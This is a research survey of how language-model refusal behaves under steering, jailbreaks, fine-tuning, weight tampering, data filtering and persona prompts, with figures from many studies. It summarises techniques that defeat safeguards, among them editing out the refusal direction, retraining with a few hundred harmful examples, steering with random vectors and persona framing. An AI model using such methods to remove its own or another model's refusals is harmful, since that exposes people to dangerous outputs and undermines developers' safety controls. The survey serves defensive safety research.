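Steering can also create a weakness that doesn't show up in tests on plain harmful requests. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) used five methods to make models refuse fewer harmless requests. Three added a vector found by difference in means, by a linear classifier or by optimising for the desired answers. A fourth combined the last two approaches. The fifth removed a direction for false refusals after separating it from the direction for justified ones. Their examples of desired behaviour also included refusals of harmful requests.

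They then tested harmful requests on their own, and 100 harmful requests combined with each of 25 known jailbreaks. An answer counted as safe unless a classifier judged it harmful. Each cell gives the unsteered rate, followed by the range of changes in percentage points across the five methods.

| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safe answers to plain harmful requests | Safe answers to jailbreaks |
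|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% (+4 to +10) | 97% (−10 to +1) | 55% (−30 to −19) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% (+4 to +10) | 88% (−3 to +5) | 60% (−18 to −5) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68% (+16 to +32) | 95% (−8 to +1) | 92% (−15 to −8) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63% (+9 to +18) | 92% (+4) | 60% (−16 to −10) |

Resistance to jailbreaks fell in all 20 combinations of model and method, while safety on plain harmful requests usually changed little. Results were similar when the training examples left out refusals of harmful requests, so including those refusals did not protect against jailbreaks.

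Steering can reduce safety more under jailbreaks than on plain harmful requests, and a higher threshold for refusing explains part of the difference. Plain requests usually produce much more evidence for refusal than the model needs, so raising the threshold changes few of those decisions. Jailbreaks lie closer to the threshold, so raising it changes more of them. With difference-in-means steering on Llama-3.1-8B, safety on plain requests fell from 97% to 93%. A threshold shift large enough to cause that drop would cut safety under jailbreaks from 55% to about 39%, but safety fell to 27%. In Gemma, safety on plain requests rose while safety under jailbreaks fell, which a uniform shift in the threshold can't produce.

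Goyal and Daumé argue that jailbreaks move the activations of harmful requests toward those of harmless ones, so steering meant for harmless requests also makes the model more willing to answer the disguised harmful ones. Their plots are consistent with this but show only two dimensions of the activations. They tested a fixed set of jailbreaks, so an adaptive attacker might do more damage. They suggest tuning the steering on jailbreaks but warn that this may not generalise to new attacks.

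### Training a model to treat a jailbreak like the plain request

Activation consistency training starts from the fact that a model often refuses a plain request but answers the same request inside a jailbreak. Shah and colleagues paired about 100 harmful requests with jailbreak versions. A frozen copy of the model reads the plain request, and the model in training reads the jailbreak. The loss is

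loss = sum of ‖h(jailbreak) − h₀(plain request)‖²

where h is the activation in the model being trained and h₀ the activation in the frozen copy. The sum covers every layer, but only the roughly six template tokens that both prompts share just before the answer. The same loss on ordinary requests keeps the model's other behaviour in place. The method doesn't need written refusals, but it relies on the original model refusing the plain request, because otherwise the training would reproduce its willingness to answer.

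The researchers compared this with output consistency training, which teaches the model to respond to the jailbreak with the reasoning and answer that the original model gave to the plain request. Each cell shows attack success first on the fixed jailbreaks, then under an adaptive attacker trained separately against that version of the model.

| Model | No added training | Activation consistency | Output consistency |
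|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12% / 94% | 5% / 1% | 0% / 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 18% / 30% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63% / 100% | 2% / 14% | 51% / 36% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 74% / 88% | 11% / 33% | 14% / 57% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 30% / 97% | 1% / 0% | 0% / 15% |

Activation consistency training did at least as well as output training against the adaptive attacker on every model. For Phi-4-reasoning, output training stopped every fixed jailbreak but let through 15% of the adaptive ones, so testing on the fixed set alone would overstate its protection.

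A model with zero successful attacks may still be unsafe. The true success rate could be as high as about 4% even if none of 100 requests succeeds, and another attacker might find prompts that this one missed. With output training, Qwen3-1.7B did worse on the fixed set than against the adaptive attacker, so the attacker hadn't found every weakness.

The training also lowered general knowledge scores by 3 to 8 percentage points, compared with 0.4 to 2.4 for output training. Shah and colleagues did not measure how often the trained models refuse harmless requests that look harmful, so the method's full effect on the models' usefulness is unknown.

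The same approach was much weaker against prompt injection. After training to resist it, Qwen3-8B followed the planted instruction in fewer than 1% of fixed attacks on one benchmark, but an adaptive attacker succeeded on 59% of examples.

### Does the trained defence reduce to one direction?

Shah and colleagues tested whether steering could reproduce or undo the training. At each layer they computed

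d = average of (activation after training − activation before training)

at the shared tokens, and rescaled it to length 1. They then added d to the original model and subtracted it from the trained one. If the defence were a single direction at each layer, the first step should create it and the second should remove it.

| Model | Original model with d added: jailbreaks refused | Trained model with d subtracted: jailbreaks refused | Original model with d added: harmless prompts refused |
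|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 1% | 21% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99% | 0% | 56% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 72% | 5% | 36% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 34% | 98% | 5% |

The two Qwen3 models fit the prediction for jailbreaks. The Phi-4 result is less certain because many steered answers were empty. Subtracting the direction barely affected Gemma. GPT-OSS-20B refused about half the jailbreaks with the direction added but gave no usable results in the other tests. The tests neither establish nor rule out a single direction in these models, because a better choice of layers or strength might produce a clearer result.

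Even in Qwen3-8B, the vector was not a full substitute for training. At the strength used in the table, steering stopped every jailbreak but also made the model refuse a fifth of harmless prompts. Halving the strength removed these false refusals, but steering then stopped only 61% of jailbreaks.

### Safety system prompts

Borah and colleagues tested safety prompts on Llama, and Zheng, Xu and colleagues tested them on Qwen3, but both used fixed jailbreaks. The audit in *Breaking the Assumptions* didn't cover system-prompt changes. The large benefit on Qwen3 therefore doesn't show how a prompt would hold up against someone who keeps rewriting a request until it works.

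A handwritten safety prompt is probably fragile. It mostly lowers the threshold for refusing, and by only about 0.12 in Borah and colleagues' test. A rewording that lowered the evidence for refusal by the same amount would cancel the benefit. An attacker can also write text that contradicts the safety prompt. A reasoning model that checks each request against a detailed policy might resist better, but this needs testing with adaptive attacks.

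### When detecting the harm is not enough

Many of the gate's failures occur because harm goes undetected, which probably also contributes to the damage from steering against over-refusal. Missed detections don't explain the persona jailbreaks that still worked on Falcon-Mamba in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, because 30% succeeded both with the gate and with steering on every prompt. With the gate, 169 of 200 answers opened with a disclaimer, compared with 13 without steering, but some then went on to comply.

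On Mistral-7B, the detector flagged every harmful prompt, yet steering raised the success rate of persona jailbreaks from 63.5% to 78.0%. Adding the refusal vector and also suppressing a separate direction for the persona reduced attack success on Falcon-Mamba to 17.5%, but this did not work on RWKV-6 or a hybrid model.

Output training has a different weakness. Shah and colleagues replaced the trained models' reasoning with reasoning from the original model that favoured answering the harmful request. Most models with output training then complied, while those with activation training still refused at least 98% of the time. An adversary who can only write prompts can't replace a model's reasoning directly, but a prompt that leads the model to reason similarly might have the same effect.

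The three methods fail for different reasons. A better detector would help a steering gate that misses disguised requests, but it would not stop a model from abandoning a refusal it has started. Output training needs to produce refusals that hold even when the model reasons badly, and a safety prompt needs to do more than lower the threshold for refusing.

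## What survives an adversary who can retrain or edit the model?

Little of a model's refusal survives an adversary who has its weights. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open models by retraining them or disturbing their activations. All 21 then answered harmful requests in detail while keeping most of their general ability. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data gives longer-lasting protection, but only against harms that depend on specialist knowledge.

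### Three levels of access

An adversary can have one of three levels of access to a model. At the first, they can only chat with the model as its provider runs it. At the second, they can use the fine-tuning services that some providers sell, in which a customer uploads training examples and the provider trains and hosts a private copy of the model. At the third, they have the weights, because the developer published them or someone stole them.

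| Access | Safety system prompt | Run-time steering | Trained refusal | What the provider can still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Stays in place | Stays in place | Stays in place, though jailbreaks may get past it | Monitor, filter, correct or withdraw the model |
| Fine-tuning through a service | Stays, but the retrained model may follow it less | Stays, but the vector may no longer fit | Adversary can weaken or remove it | All of the above, and screen the training data |
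| Possession of the weights | Adversary can leave it out | Adversary can leave it out | Adversary can train it away or edit it out | Almost nothing |

Anyone who runs the weights also controls the software around them, so they can remove a system prompt or a steering step without any training. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that separate filters on the model's input and output are just as easy to disable. Any lasting protection against this adversary therefore has to come from what training has done to the weights. The developer also can't correct mistakes in copies that people have already downloaded, because nobody can recall them.

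A fine-tuning service gives the provider more control. The provider can reject harmful examples, restrict how training changes the model, or repair the model afterwards. But Hossain and colleagues note that customers can design training data that passes the provider's screening and still makes the model harmful.

### Shallow alignment

An influential early explanation of why refusal is so easy to remove was that safety training is shallow. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that it mainly changes the first few tokens of the answer. The probability of a whole answer is the product of two parts:

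P(answer) = P(first few tokens) × P(the rest, given those tokens)

Shallow safety training makes a model very unlikely to start complying with a harmful request, but it barely changes how the model would continue if it did start. Retraining that makes the model start complying again therefore restores the rest of the harmful answer.

Later work partly supports this account. Labunets moved activations along the refusal direction with simulated training steps that used only the first token of each refusal, but the study didn't measure what later tokens contribute. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Jain and colleagues see the small change from safety training as a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has.

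Extending safety training to later parts of the answer helps against jailbreaks, but it hasn't made refusal hard to remove. Retraining still removes the effect of circuit breakers, for example, even though they act throughout the answer.

### How quickly retraining removes refusal

Chua and colleagues designed HARC to resist hostile prompts, but they also tested it against retraining. They fine-tuned the defended Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests with harmful answers and regularly checked how often it complied. After roughly 160 examples, the model behaved as it had before HARC. Plain supervised safety training lasted about as long, and circuit breakers gave partial protection until about 400 examples. The RepBend model never complied, but it was already refusing nearly everything, so we can infer little about its durability from this test.

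HARC changes activations along only a few directions. The researchers say this protects the model's ordinary behaviour but also makes HARC easier to undo, because an adversary has to reverse the change only along those directions. Circuit breakers alter the whole activation at two layers, so an adversary has more to undo.

This explanation is plausible but untested. Supervised training isn't confined to a few directions, yet it failed just as quickly. Perhaps it produces a narrow change anyway, as Jain and colleagues' results suggest. A better test would be to train several versions that differ only in how many directions they change. The difference hardly matters to an adversary, because anyone who can collect 160 harmful examples can probably collect 400.

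### Editing out the refusal direction

An adversary with the weights can also remove the refusal direction without retraining. Training on more varied refusals makes this harder. Labunets found that removing one direction lowered the refusal rate by up to 55 percentage points in models trained on refusals with 8 different openings, and by up to 37.5 points in models trained with 16. In both cases, the edit worked best soon after the model had learned to refuse and became less effective with further training.

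The test was small and seems to have used the same 40 chemistry questions as the training, in which case the gap between 55 and 37.5 points is seven answers. It also covered removing only one vector. Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that control refusal, so removing more of them might cancel the benefit. However, Labunets computed each vector from the same prompts used to test it, which favoured the adversary.

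A model that still refuses after its refusal direction is removed may not resist retraining. ReFAT trains models to withstand that removal, but when Hossain and colleagues tested it among other defences, the ReFAT model also gave harmful answers after the worst attack.

### The harm signal outlasts refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to stop refusing left its harmfulness signal largely intact. If a customer used a fine-tuning service to remove refusal, a provider that still runs the model could use the signal in the customer's private copy to detect and block harmful requests. This detector would need further testing, because the fine-tuning in the experiment targeted refusal, and an adversary who knew about the detector might choose training data that also disturbs the harmfulness signal.

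The signal offers no such protection once the adversary has the weights, because the model may still represent a request as harmful but no defender is there to act on it.

### Training against simulated tampering

Tamper-resistant training tries to prepare a model for hostile retraining. One well-known method, TAR, simulates an adversary's fine-tuning again and again during safety training, and adjusts the weights so that the protection still holds afterwards. In outline,

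loss = a · (harm after the simulated fine-tuning) + b · (loss of ordinary ability)

where a and b set the balance between the two aims.

Researchers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. Casper and colleagues report that the best defences have lasted only several hundred training steps in other groups' tests, and ordinary safety training often fails within dozens of steps. Defences may look stronger in their developers' tests partly because the developers try only a few attack settings.

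Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. They rated answers from 0 to 1 by whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. They excluded attacks that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, by more than a tenth. Without this limit, the retraining that made Qwen3-8B look most harmful also cut its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%, which would leave the model of little use to an adversary.

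The worst attack on each model produced a harmfulness score above 0.74. The score was 0.88 for Llama-3-8B without an added defence. TAR reduced this to 0.76, but the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Some of that loss came from ignoring the required answer format, but most came from wrong answers. CRL, an extension of circuit breakers, preserved general ability, but its harmfulness score still reached 0.87. Larger models were no safer in preliminary tests, where retraining raised Llama-3-70B's score to 0.93.

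Some defences did better against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. Booster, which trains a model to respond less to harmful updates, cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 after the researchers tuned Booster against this attack. On the base version of Llama-3-8B, the score fell only from 0.56 to 0.41. Neither Booster nor a version of TAR kept any model below 0.82 under full-strength retraining. Such defences may be more useful for a fine-tuning service than for a published model, because the service's provider can limit the training and the share of harmful data.

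### Refusing to answer and not knowing the answer

All of these defences try to keep a capable model from using its abilities for harm. A developer can also try to prevent the model from acquiring a dangerous ability in the first place. How much harm a model can do depends on both factors, roughly

expected harm = (chance that the model complies) × (usefulness of its answer)

Suppose a model complies with 2% of harmful requests and its answers have a usefulness of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its expected harm, compliance multiplied by usefulness, is about 0.02. If retraining raises compliance to 98%, expected harm rises to 0.88. If the model knows little about the subject and its answers have a usefulness of 0.2, the same retraining raises expected harm to only 0.20.

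Compliance is probably also easier to restore than knowledge. Refusal is a fairly general behavior, so training a model to comply on some topics can make it comply on others. Missing knowledge consists of many separate facts, which an adversary has to find and teach to the model.

Removing text from the training data doesn't work well against every kind of harm. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) examined models that another group had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. These models did not consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered ones. The researchers suspect that filtering can stop a model from learning precise facts, which appear in relatively few documents, but not from learning tendencies such as toxicity or compliance, which don't require precise knowledge.

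Removing knowledge also affects legitimate users. A model trained to refuse can still help a vaccine researcher if it classifies the request correctly, but a model trained without the relevant virology cannot. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could give trusted users access to a separate database of the missing material. This is possible only if the provider hosts the model.

### How long filtering lasts

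The best durability figure for a language model comes from the same work, in which O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing text related to biological threats. Their strongest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder version ran a small classifier on some of the flagged documents to determine which to keep. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model.

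The researchers measured knowledge with questions about biology related to biological threats but not itself dangerous. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone and added a version in which the model never saw the options together. The filtered models scored at chance on that version. Their general ability showed no loss.

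The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the kind of material that had been removed, more than ten times as much as the post-training defences in the comparison. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls strict filtering the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far. In its tests on models of protein sequences, removing viral proteins from the training data weakened performance on viral proteins but not on others, and the effect was stronger in larger models.

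Even 10,000 steps is still not much computation, as the fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours on two specialised processors. O'Brien and colleagues think an adversary would find good training data harder to obtain than computing power. The harmless dataset they used as a stand-in for harmful data, together with its related datasets and tests, had cost more than $200,000 to make. However, nobody has established how much data an adversary would need.

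Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make filtering last longer by also training against the unwanted material. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed the most medical fifth of the training text. During pretraining, most steps lowered the model's prediction error on the remaining text as usual. After every 50 such steps, one extra step raised the error on some of the removed documents. In outline, with θ for the weights, η for the step size and c for the strength of suppression,

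ordinary step: θ ← θ − η · (gradient of the error on remaining text)

suppression step: θ ← θ + cη · (gradient of the error on medical text)

They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers and counted how many training tokens it needed to match an unfiltered model at predicting such papers.

| Method | Model with 113 million parameters | Model with 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.13 million tokens | 0.10 million tokens |
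| Filtering, then unlearning after pretraining | 0.17 million | 0.15 million |
| Filtering individual medical words | 0.16 million | 0.23 million |
| Filtering and suppression during pretraining | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |

With suppression, the larger model took about 20 times as much retraining as with filtering alone, and its error on general text hardly increased. The benefit of suppression grew with model size, while unlearning after pretraining helped little at either size. But every model caught up with the unfiltered one, and 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the larger model's pretraining tokens.

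Filtering alone failed after 0.10 million tokens here but held up for as many as 305 million in O'Brien and colleagues' tests. The main reason is probably that the test here measured how well a model predicts medical papers, while theirs measured how well it answers factual questions. A model can get much better at predicting papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, without learning the facts it would need to answer questions. The models and subjects also differed. It is therefore unclear how much suppression would add to the protection O'Brien and colleagues measured.

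### What filtering leaves open

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that filtering is uniquely durable because nobody can reactivate an ability that a model never learned. An adversary can still teach the ability, as both sets of experiments show, or supply the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on questions when given a scientific abstract containing the answer.

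Adding circuit breakers helped here because they stopped the model from using such a passage. Combining them with filtering gave the best overall resistance across the attacks tested. But no defence or combination of defences held when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied the passage.

Filtering may also be hard to do well at the scale of a commercial model. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which it was ineffective for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model family, and note that developers rarely publish enough detail to explain such differences. They also leave open whether filtering can work in subjects such as computer security, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

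## Can changes made for other purposes weaken refusal?

Changes made for other purposes can weaken refusal, sometimes severely. Researchers have seen this after steering a model toward a harmless goal, fine-tuning it on harmless data or giving it a role in the prompt. In tests on small open models, fine-tuning weakened refusal the most, though the result depended heavily on the data and the training method. A developer who tests only for the intended improvement won't notice that refusal has weakened.

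### Steering toward harmless goals

Goyal and Daumé found that steering models to reduce over-refusal makes them easier to jailbreak. Vectors with no obvious connection to refusal can also weaken it. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) added random vectors to the residual streams of open models and tested the models on the 100 harmful requests in the JailbreakBench benchmark. Harmful compliance rose from 0% to between 2% and 27%, depending on the model and the request. In Llama-3-8B, it averaged 17%, ranging from 6% for requests for expert advice to 27% for requests about malware.

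The researchers also steered Llama-3.1-8B along 1,000 sparse-autoencoder features, many of them for harmless concepts such as "brand identity". In a test with a single request, features raised compliance 2 to 4 percentage points more than random vectors did. The revised results for the 100 requests don't show such a gap: 353 features broke refusal on at least five requests, compared with 387 of 1,000 random vectors. The first version had reported 668 such features. The most potent feature broke refusal on 35 requests, down from 49 in the first version.

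A feature that weakened refusal of one request rarely did so for another, even within the same category of harm. A developer therefore can't list the dangerous features, and a vector that passes a test on a few requests may still weaken refusal of others.

These interventions were strong, with added vectors often one and a half to two times as long as the average activation. But steering with the "brand identity" feature also made Llama-3.1-8B give harmful answers at the default settings of a public steering service. In some of them, the model gave a disclaimer and then complied.

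In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds of steering that a developer might want. Compliance steering uses a reversed refusal vector, computed from harmless instructions, to make a model refuse fewer harmless requests. JSON steering makes it answer in JSON, a structured format that other software can read. The JSON vector is the average difference between requests with and without an instruction to use JSON.

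Compliance steering and JSON steering both had their intended effects, but they also weakened refusal of unmodified harmful requests in all three models tested. Compliance steering raised attack success on Llama-3-8B from 2% to 38.5%, while refusals of harmless requests fell only from 2% to zero. JSON steering weakened refusal less, raising attack success on Llama-2-7B from 0% to 11.5%. An automated attack that rewrites harmful requests succeeded on 77% of them against the unsteered Llama-2-7B, 89% with JSON steering and 95% with compliance steering.

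Steering for another purpose can also strengthen refusal. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six models toward traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness. Attack success on plain harmful requests usually changed by less than 15 points. With simple jailbreak templates, it rose by as much as 57 points and fell by as much as 50. Steering toward opposition to LGBTQ rights made models harder to jailbreak but also made them refuse harmless requests much more often, so a lower attack success rate doesn't mean a better model.

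Refusal is only one of the things that steering can disturb. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, covered seven aspects of safety with 17 datasets: harmfulness, bias, hallucination, social behaviours, reasoning, honesty, and moral and political judgement. They steered for one aspect at a time and measured the side effects on the others as

side effect = √( average of (score after steering − score before)² over the other datasets )

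Steering barely changed reasoning. It had the most effect on social behaviours, such as flattering the user, and on moral and political judgement. Gating the steering usually reduced side effects but never removed them. In one case, gated steering meant to make Llama-3.1-8B contradict its source text less often also partly jailbroke the model and made it more biased.

The formula averages over datasets, so it can hide a serious loss. If refusal drops by 20 points on one of 16 datasets and nothing else changes, the side effect is only 5 points.

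### Fine-tuning on harmless data

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data weakened refusal in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, though less than the harmful data they used in deliberate attacks. They suggested that fine-tuning might erase some of the effects of safety training, or that training for helpfulness might make the models less harmless.

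Later experiments found large effects from very little data. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B on 100 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Attack success rose from 6.2% to 75.4% for Llama, and from 7.3% to 63.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. Extra safety training beforehand gave little protection. A Llama model trained on 10,000 additional refusals started at 0% and still reached 59.6%.

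This training was harsh, with five passes over the examples, and Llama's general knowledge score also fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. LoRA, which trains only small matrices added to the model, delayed the damage to refusal but didn't prevent it. Attack success was 2.4% after 100 examples, lower than before training, but reached 44.8% after 5,000.

Screening out training examples that conflict with safety reduces the damage to refusal but leaves much of it. When Guo and colleagues picked the 100 examples that conflicted least with safety, attack success still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples. The earlier explanation that a few unusual examples push the weights against safety therefore does not seem to account for all of the damage.

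The largest comparison is *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, which covers 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 points. The effect depended heavily on the training data. The seven main models were each fine-tuned with LoRA three times per dataset. Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 runs, another instruction dataset in 18, and coding instructions in 15. School mathematics and medical exam questions mostly left refusal intact, but the mathematics data raised harmful compliance in OLMo-2-13B by 23 to 35 points.

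General instructions may weaken refusal more than mathematics problems do because they look more like harmful requests. A request for robbery plans, for example, is worded much like a request for travel plans. The experiments don't test this explanation.

Repeating the same training with a different random seed changed compliance with harmful requests by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26, so a training recipe that produced a safe model once may not do so again.

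### Roles and formats in the prompt

There is less evidence on ordinary prompts. *PersonaHate* (2026) describes a method for generating artificial hate speech for research. Adding a persona to the request cut the refusal rate from 96.2% to 29.5% in GPT-4o-mini, from 100% to 79.9% in Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 100% to 87.7% in Claude 3 Haiku. The requests were for hateful text, which a model might treat as dialogue for a character, so the effect may be smaller for other kinds of harmful request.

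Personas can also make a model worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models with an assigned persona initially complied with more harmful requests and also refused more harmless ones, which a shift in the refusal criterion alone can't explain. But in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested 15 personas based on gender, race, religion and disability in 16 models. The personas affected false refusals less in more capable models, and the researchers think earlier work overestimated the effect.

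Restricting the answer format can take away a model's chance to refuse. *When Choices Become Risks* (2026) reports that 14 models often refused less when they had to pick from a list in which every option was unsafe. Adding a refusal option or a safety instruction reduced harmful answers in several of the more capable models.

Simply instructing a model to be helpful weakens refusal modestly. At a discriminability of 2.4, the refusal criteria that Gupta and Tanwisuth measured imply that a model would refuse about 74% of unsafe requests when prompted to answer directly and 82% when prompted to refuse. The drop could be smaller when compared with having no system prompt.

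### How the effects compare

The table lists harmful compliance in similar Llama models before and after each change. The rows with 200 training steps come from *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable*, and the others come from Korznikov et al., Xiong et al. and Guo et al.

| Change | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering with random vectors | Llama-3-8B | 0% | 17% on average |
| JSON steering | Llama-2-7B | 0% | 11.5% |
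| Compliance steering | Llama-3-8B | 2% | 38.5% |
| LoRA, mathematics or medical questions, 200 steps | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 0.3–1.4% |
| LoRA, general or coding instructions, 200 steps | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34–59% |
| All weights, general or coding instructions, 200 steps | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 54–84% |
| All weights, 100 general instructions | Llama-3.1-8B | 6.2% | 75.4% |

The studies used different requests and judges, so small gaps between their results mean little. Fine-tuning on instructions weakened refusal more than steering unrelated to refusal did, while fine-tuning on narrow tasks barely weakened it. The steering figures would change with the strength of the vector. None of these rows covers a system prompt, and the persona results come from different models and cover only one kind of harm.

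### Why refusal weakens

The proposed explanation is that safety training teaches a model to refuse when its activations are in a certain range, and later changes move them out of it. Xiong and colleagues describe a simple version. Suppose a model refuses when a score, w · h, passes a threshold, where h is the activation and w the direction that matters for refusal. Steering with a vector v changes the score to

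w · (h + αv) = w · h + α(w · v)

Jailbreaks usually score closer to the threshold than plain requests do, which would explain why the trait vectors had much larger effects on them.

Li and colleagues tested whether trait vectors weaken refusal because they overlap with the refusal direction. In five of six models, the cosine similarity between each vector and the refusal direction accounted for at least 85% of the variation in the vectors' effects on one type of jailbreak. But when the researchers removed the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction, the effects shrank by only about 15% to 25% in those models. Overlap therefore predicts the damage well but causes only part of it. The rest may come from other refusal directions, or later layers may recreate the removed part.

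Random vectors need a different explanation, because they hardly overlap with the refusal direction at all. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the typical cosine similarity is about 0.016. Their length may matter more. Adding a perpendicular vector c times as long as the activation leaves a cosine similarity with the original activation of

1 / √(1 + c²)

which is 0.45 when c is 2. Later layers rescale activations to a standard length before they process them, so every signal in the original, including the one for refusal, would shrink to less than half its usual size. Korznikov and colleagues didn't test this.

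Fine-tuning can move the activations at the last template token a long way without weakening refusal. In models with weakened refusal, the activations for harmful requests moved closer to those for harmless ones. At that token, a detector built for the original model kept a median of 38% of its original separation between the two groups in these models, compared with 87% in models that kept refusing. The signal at the last token of the request stayed intact, so harmless fine-tuning seems to weaken the link from recognising harm to refusing, without affecting recognition.

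Guo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a different method. Copying the final layer's activation from the original model into the fine-tuned one restored 97% of its preference for refusing words over complying ones. This is weak evidence about where the damage is, because the final activation almost completely determines the first word. Their better evidence is that after training on 100 harmless examples, 10 safety examples brought attack success back to 0%. That would be surprising if the model had to relearn what harm is.

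### Which tests to repeat

| Change | When to test again | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | After any change to the vector, layer or strength | Plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, harmless requests that look harmful, bias and social behaviours |
| Fine-tuning | For every trained copy, even if only the random seed differs | Plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, over-refusal, and any detector that reads activations |
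| System prompt | After any change to the role or answer format | Harmful and harmless requests, with the full prompt and the real format in place |

Xiong and colleagues recommend the retesting schedule for steering, and the other recommendations follow from the results above. Detectors need a separate check because a gate can fail along with refusal. In the models with weakened refusal, the detector at the last template token missed a median of 39% of harmful requests with its original threshold. The detector at the last token of the request missed at most 3%, so a gate is safer there.

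The tests also need enough harmful requests, because a model that complies with 5% of them will still refuse every request in a 20-request test about 36% of the time.

If fine-tuning has weakened refusal, a developer may be able to repair it with a few safety examples. In Guo and colleagues' tests, 50 such examples restored refusal even after training on 5,000 harmless ones. They found that the models mostly kept their general ability after the repair, but they didn't report over-refusal, so a developer should measure that again afterwards.

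## Can refusal be adjusted for each type of harm?

Developers and deployers can adjust refusal by type of harm, but a change aimed at one category often affects others. The most promising tools for choosing what a model refuses are a separate detector for each category and training that teaches the model to follow a written policy.

Suppose a hospital, a security firm and a children's service all use the same model:

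| | What to refuse | How readily | In what form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Help with harming a patient, but not questions about overdoses | Only in clear cases | Gives the reason and names a colleague to ask |
| Security firm | Attacks on other people's systems, but not malware analysis | Only in clear cases | Says what it left out and helps with the rest |
| Children's service | Sexual content, gambling and graphic violence | Whenever in doubt | Short and kind, with a suggestion for something else |

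Each column shows a separate adjustment, and a method that can make one may not be able to make the others. How readily the model refuses corresponds to the refusal criterion (c), but each topic now needs its own value of c.

### Choosing topics with detectors

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues report that the harmfulness direction varies from one category of risk to another, while the refusal direction is more consistent. Similarly, Joad and colleagues found that refusal vectors from different categories had almost the same effect on what a model refused. A refusal vector computed from hate speech is therefore a poor tool for making a model refuse only hate speech. The information about categories is mostly on the harmfulness side, so it is better to put the choice of category in the detector and use one refusal vector for everything:

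h′ = h + sαv

Here s is +1 if the detector places a request in a category to refuse, −1 if it places it in a category to answer, and 0 otherwise.

To build CAST, their gated steering method, Lee and colleagues took 1,300 everyday instructions and had a model rewrite each one to involve hate speech, crime planning, sexual content, legal opinions or health advice. They built each category's detector by contrasting 700 prompts from that category with 3,500 from the other categories and the everyday originals.

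Rules can combine categories. Llama 3.1 already refused many requests about crime and hate speech, and a rule that steered on "legal or health" made it refuse legal and health requests too, while it kept answering everyday ones. Mixing rules that add refusals with rules that remove them worked less well. If a request for legal advice about a planned crime triggers both a rule to refuse crime and a rule to answer legal questions, their effects can cancel out.

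Reversing a detector's test makes a model refuse anything that doesn't look like a chosen topic, which can produce, for example, an assistant that answers only health questions. The model also refused requests from four categories absent from the detector's training data, including gambling and malware, because they didn't look like the chosen topic. The method worked better for topics far from the others in meaning, so hate speech was easier to isolate than legal opinions. Prompting the model to stay on one topic did worse in most categories.

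These detectors recognise topics, but the hospital needs to separate harmful and harmless requests within a topic, such as questions about causing an overdose and questions about treating one. That would take a detector trained on both kinds of request within the same topic. The test prompts also came from the same rewriting process as the training prompts, which probably made them easier to classify than real requests.

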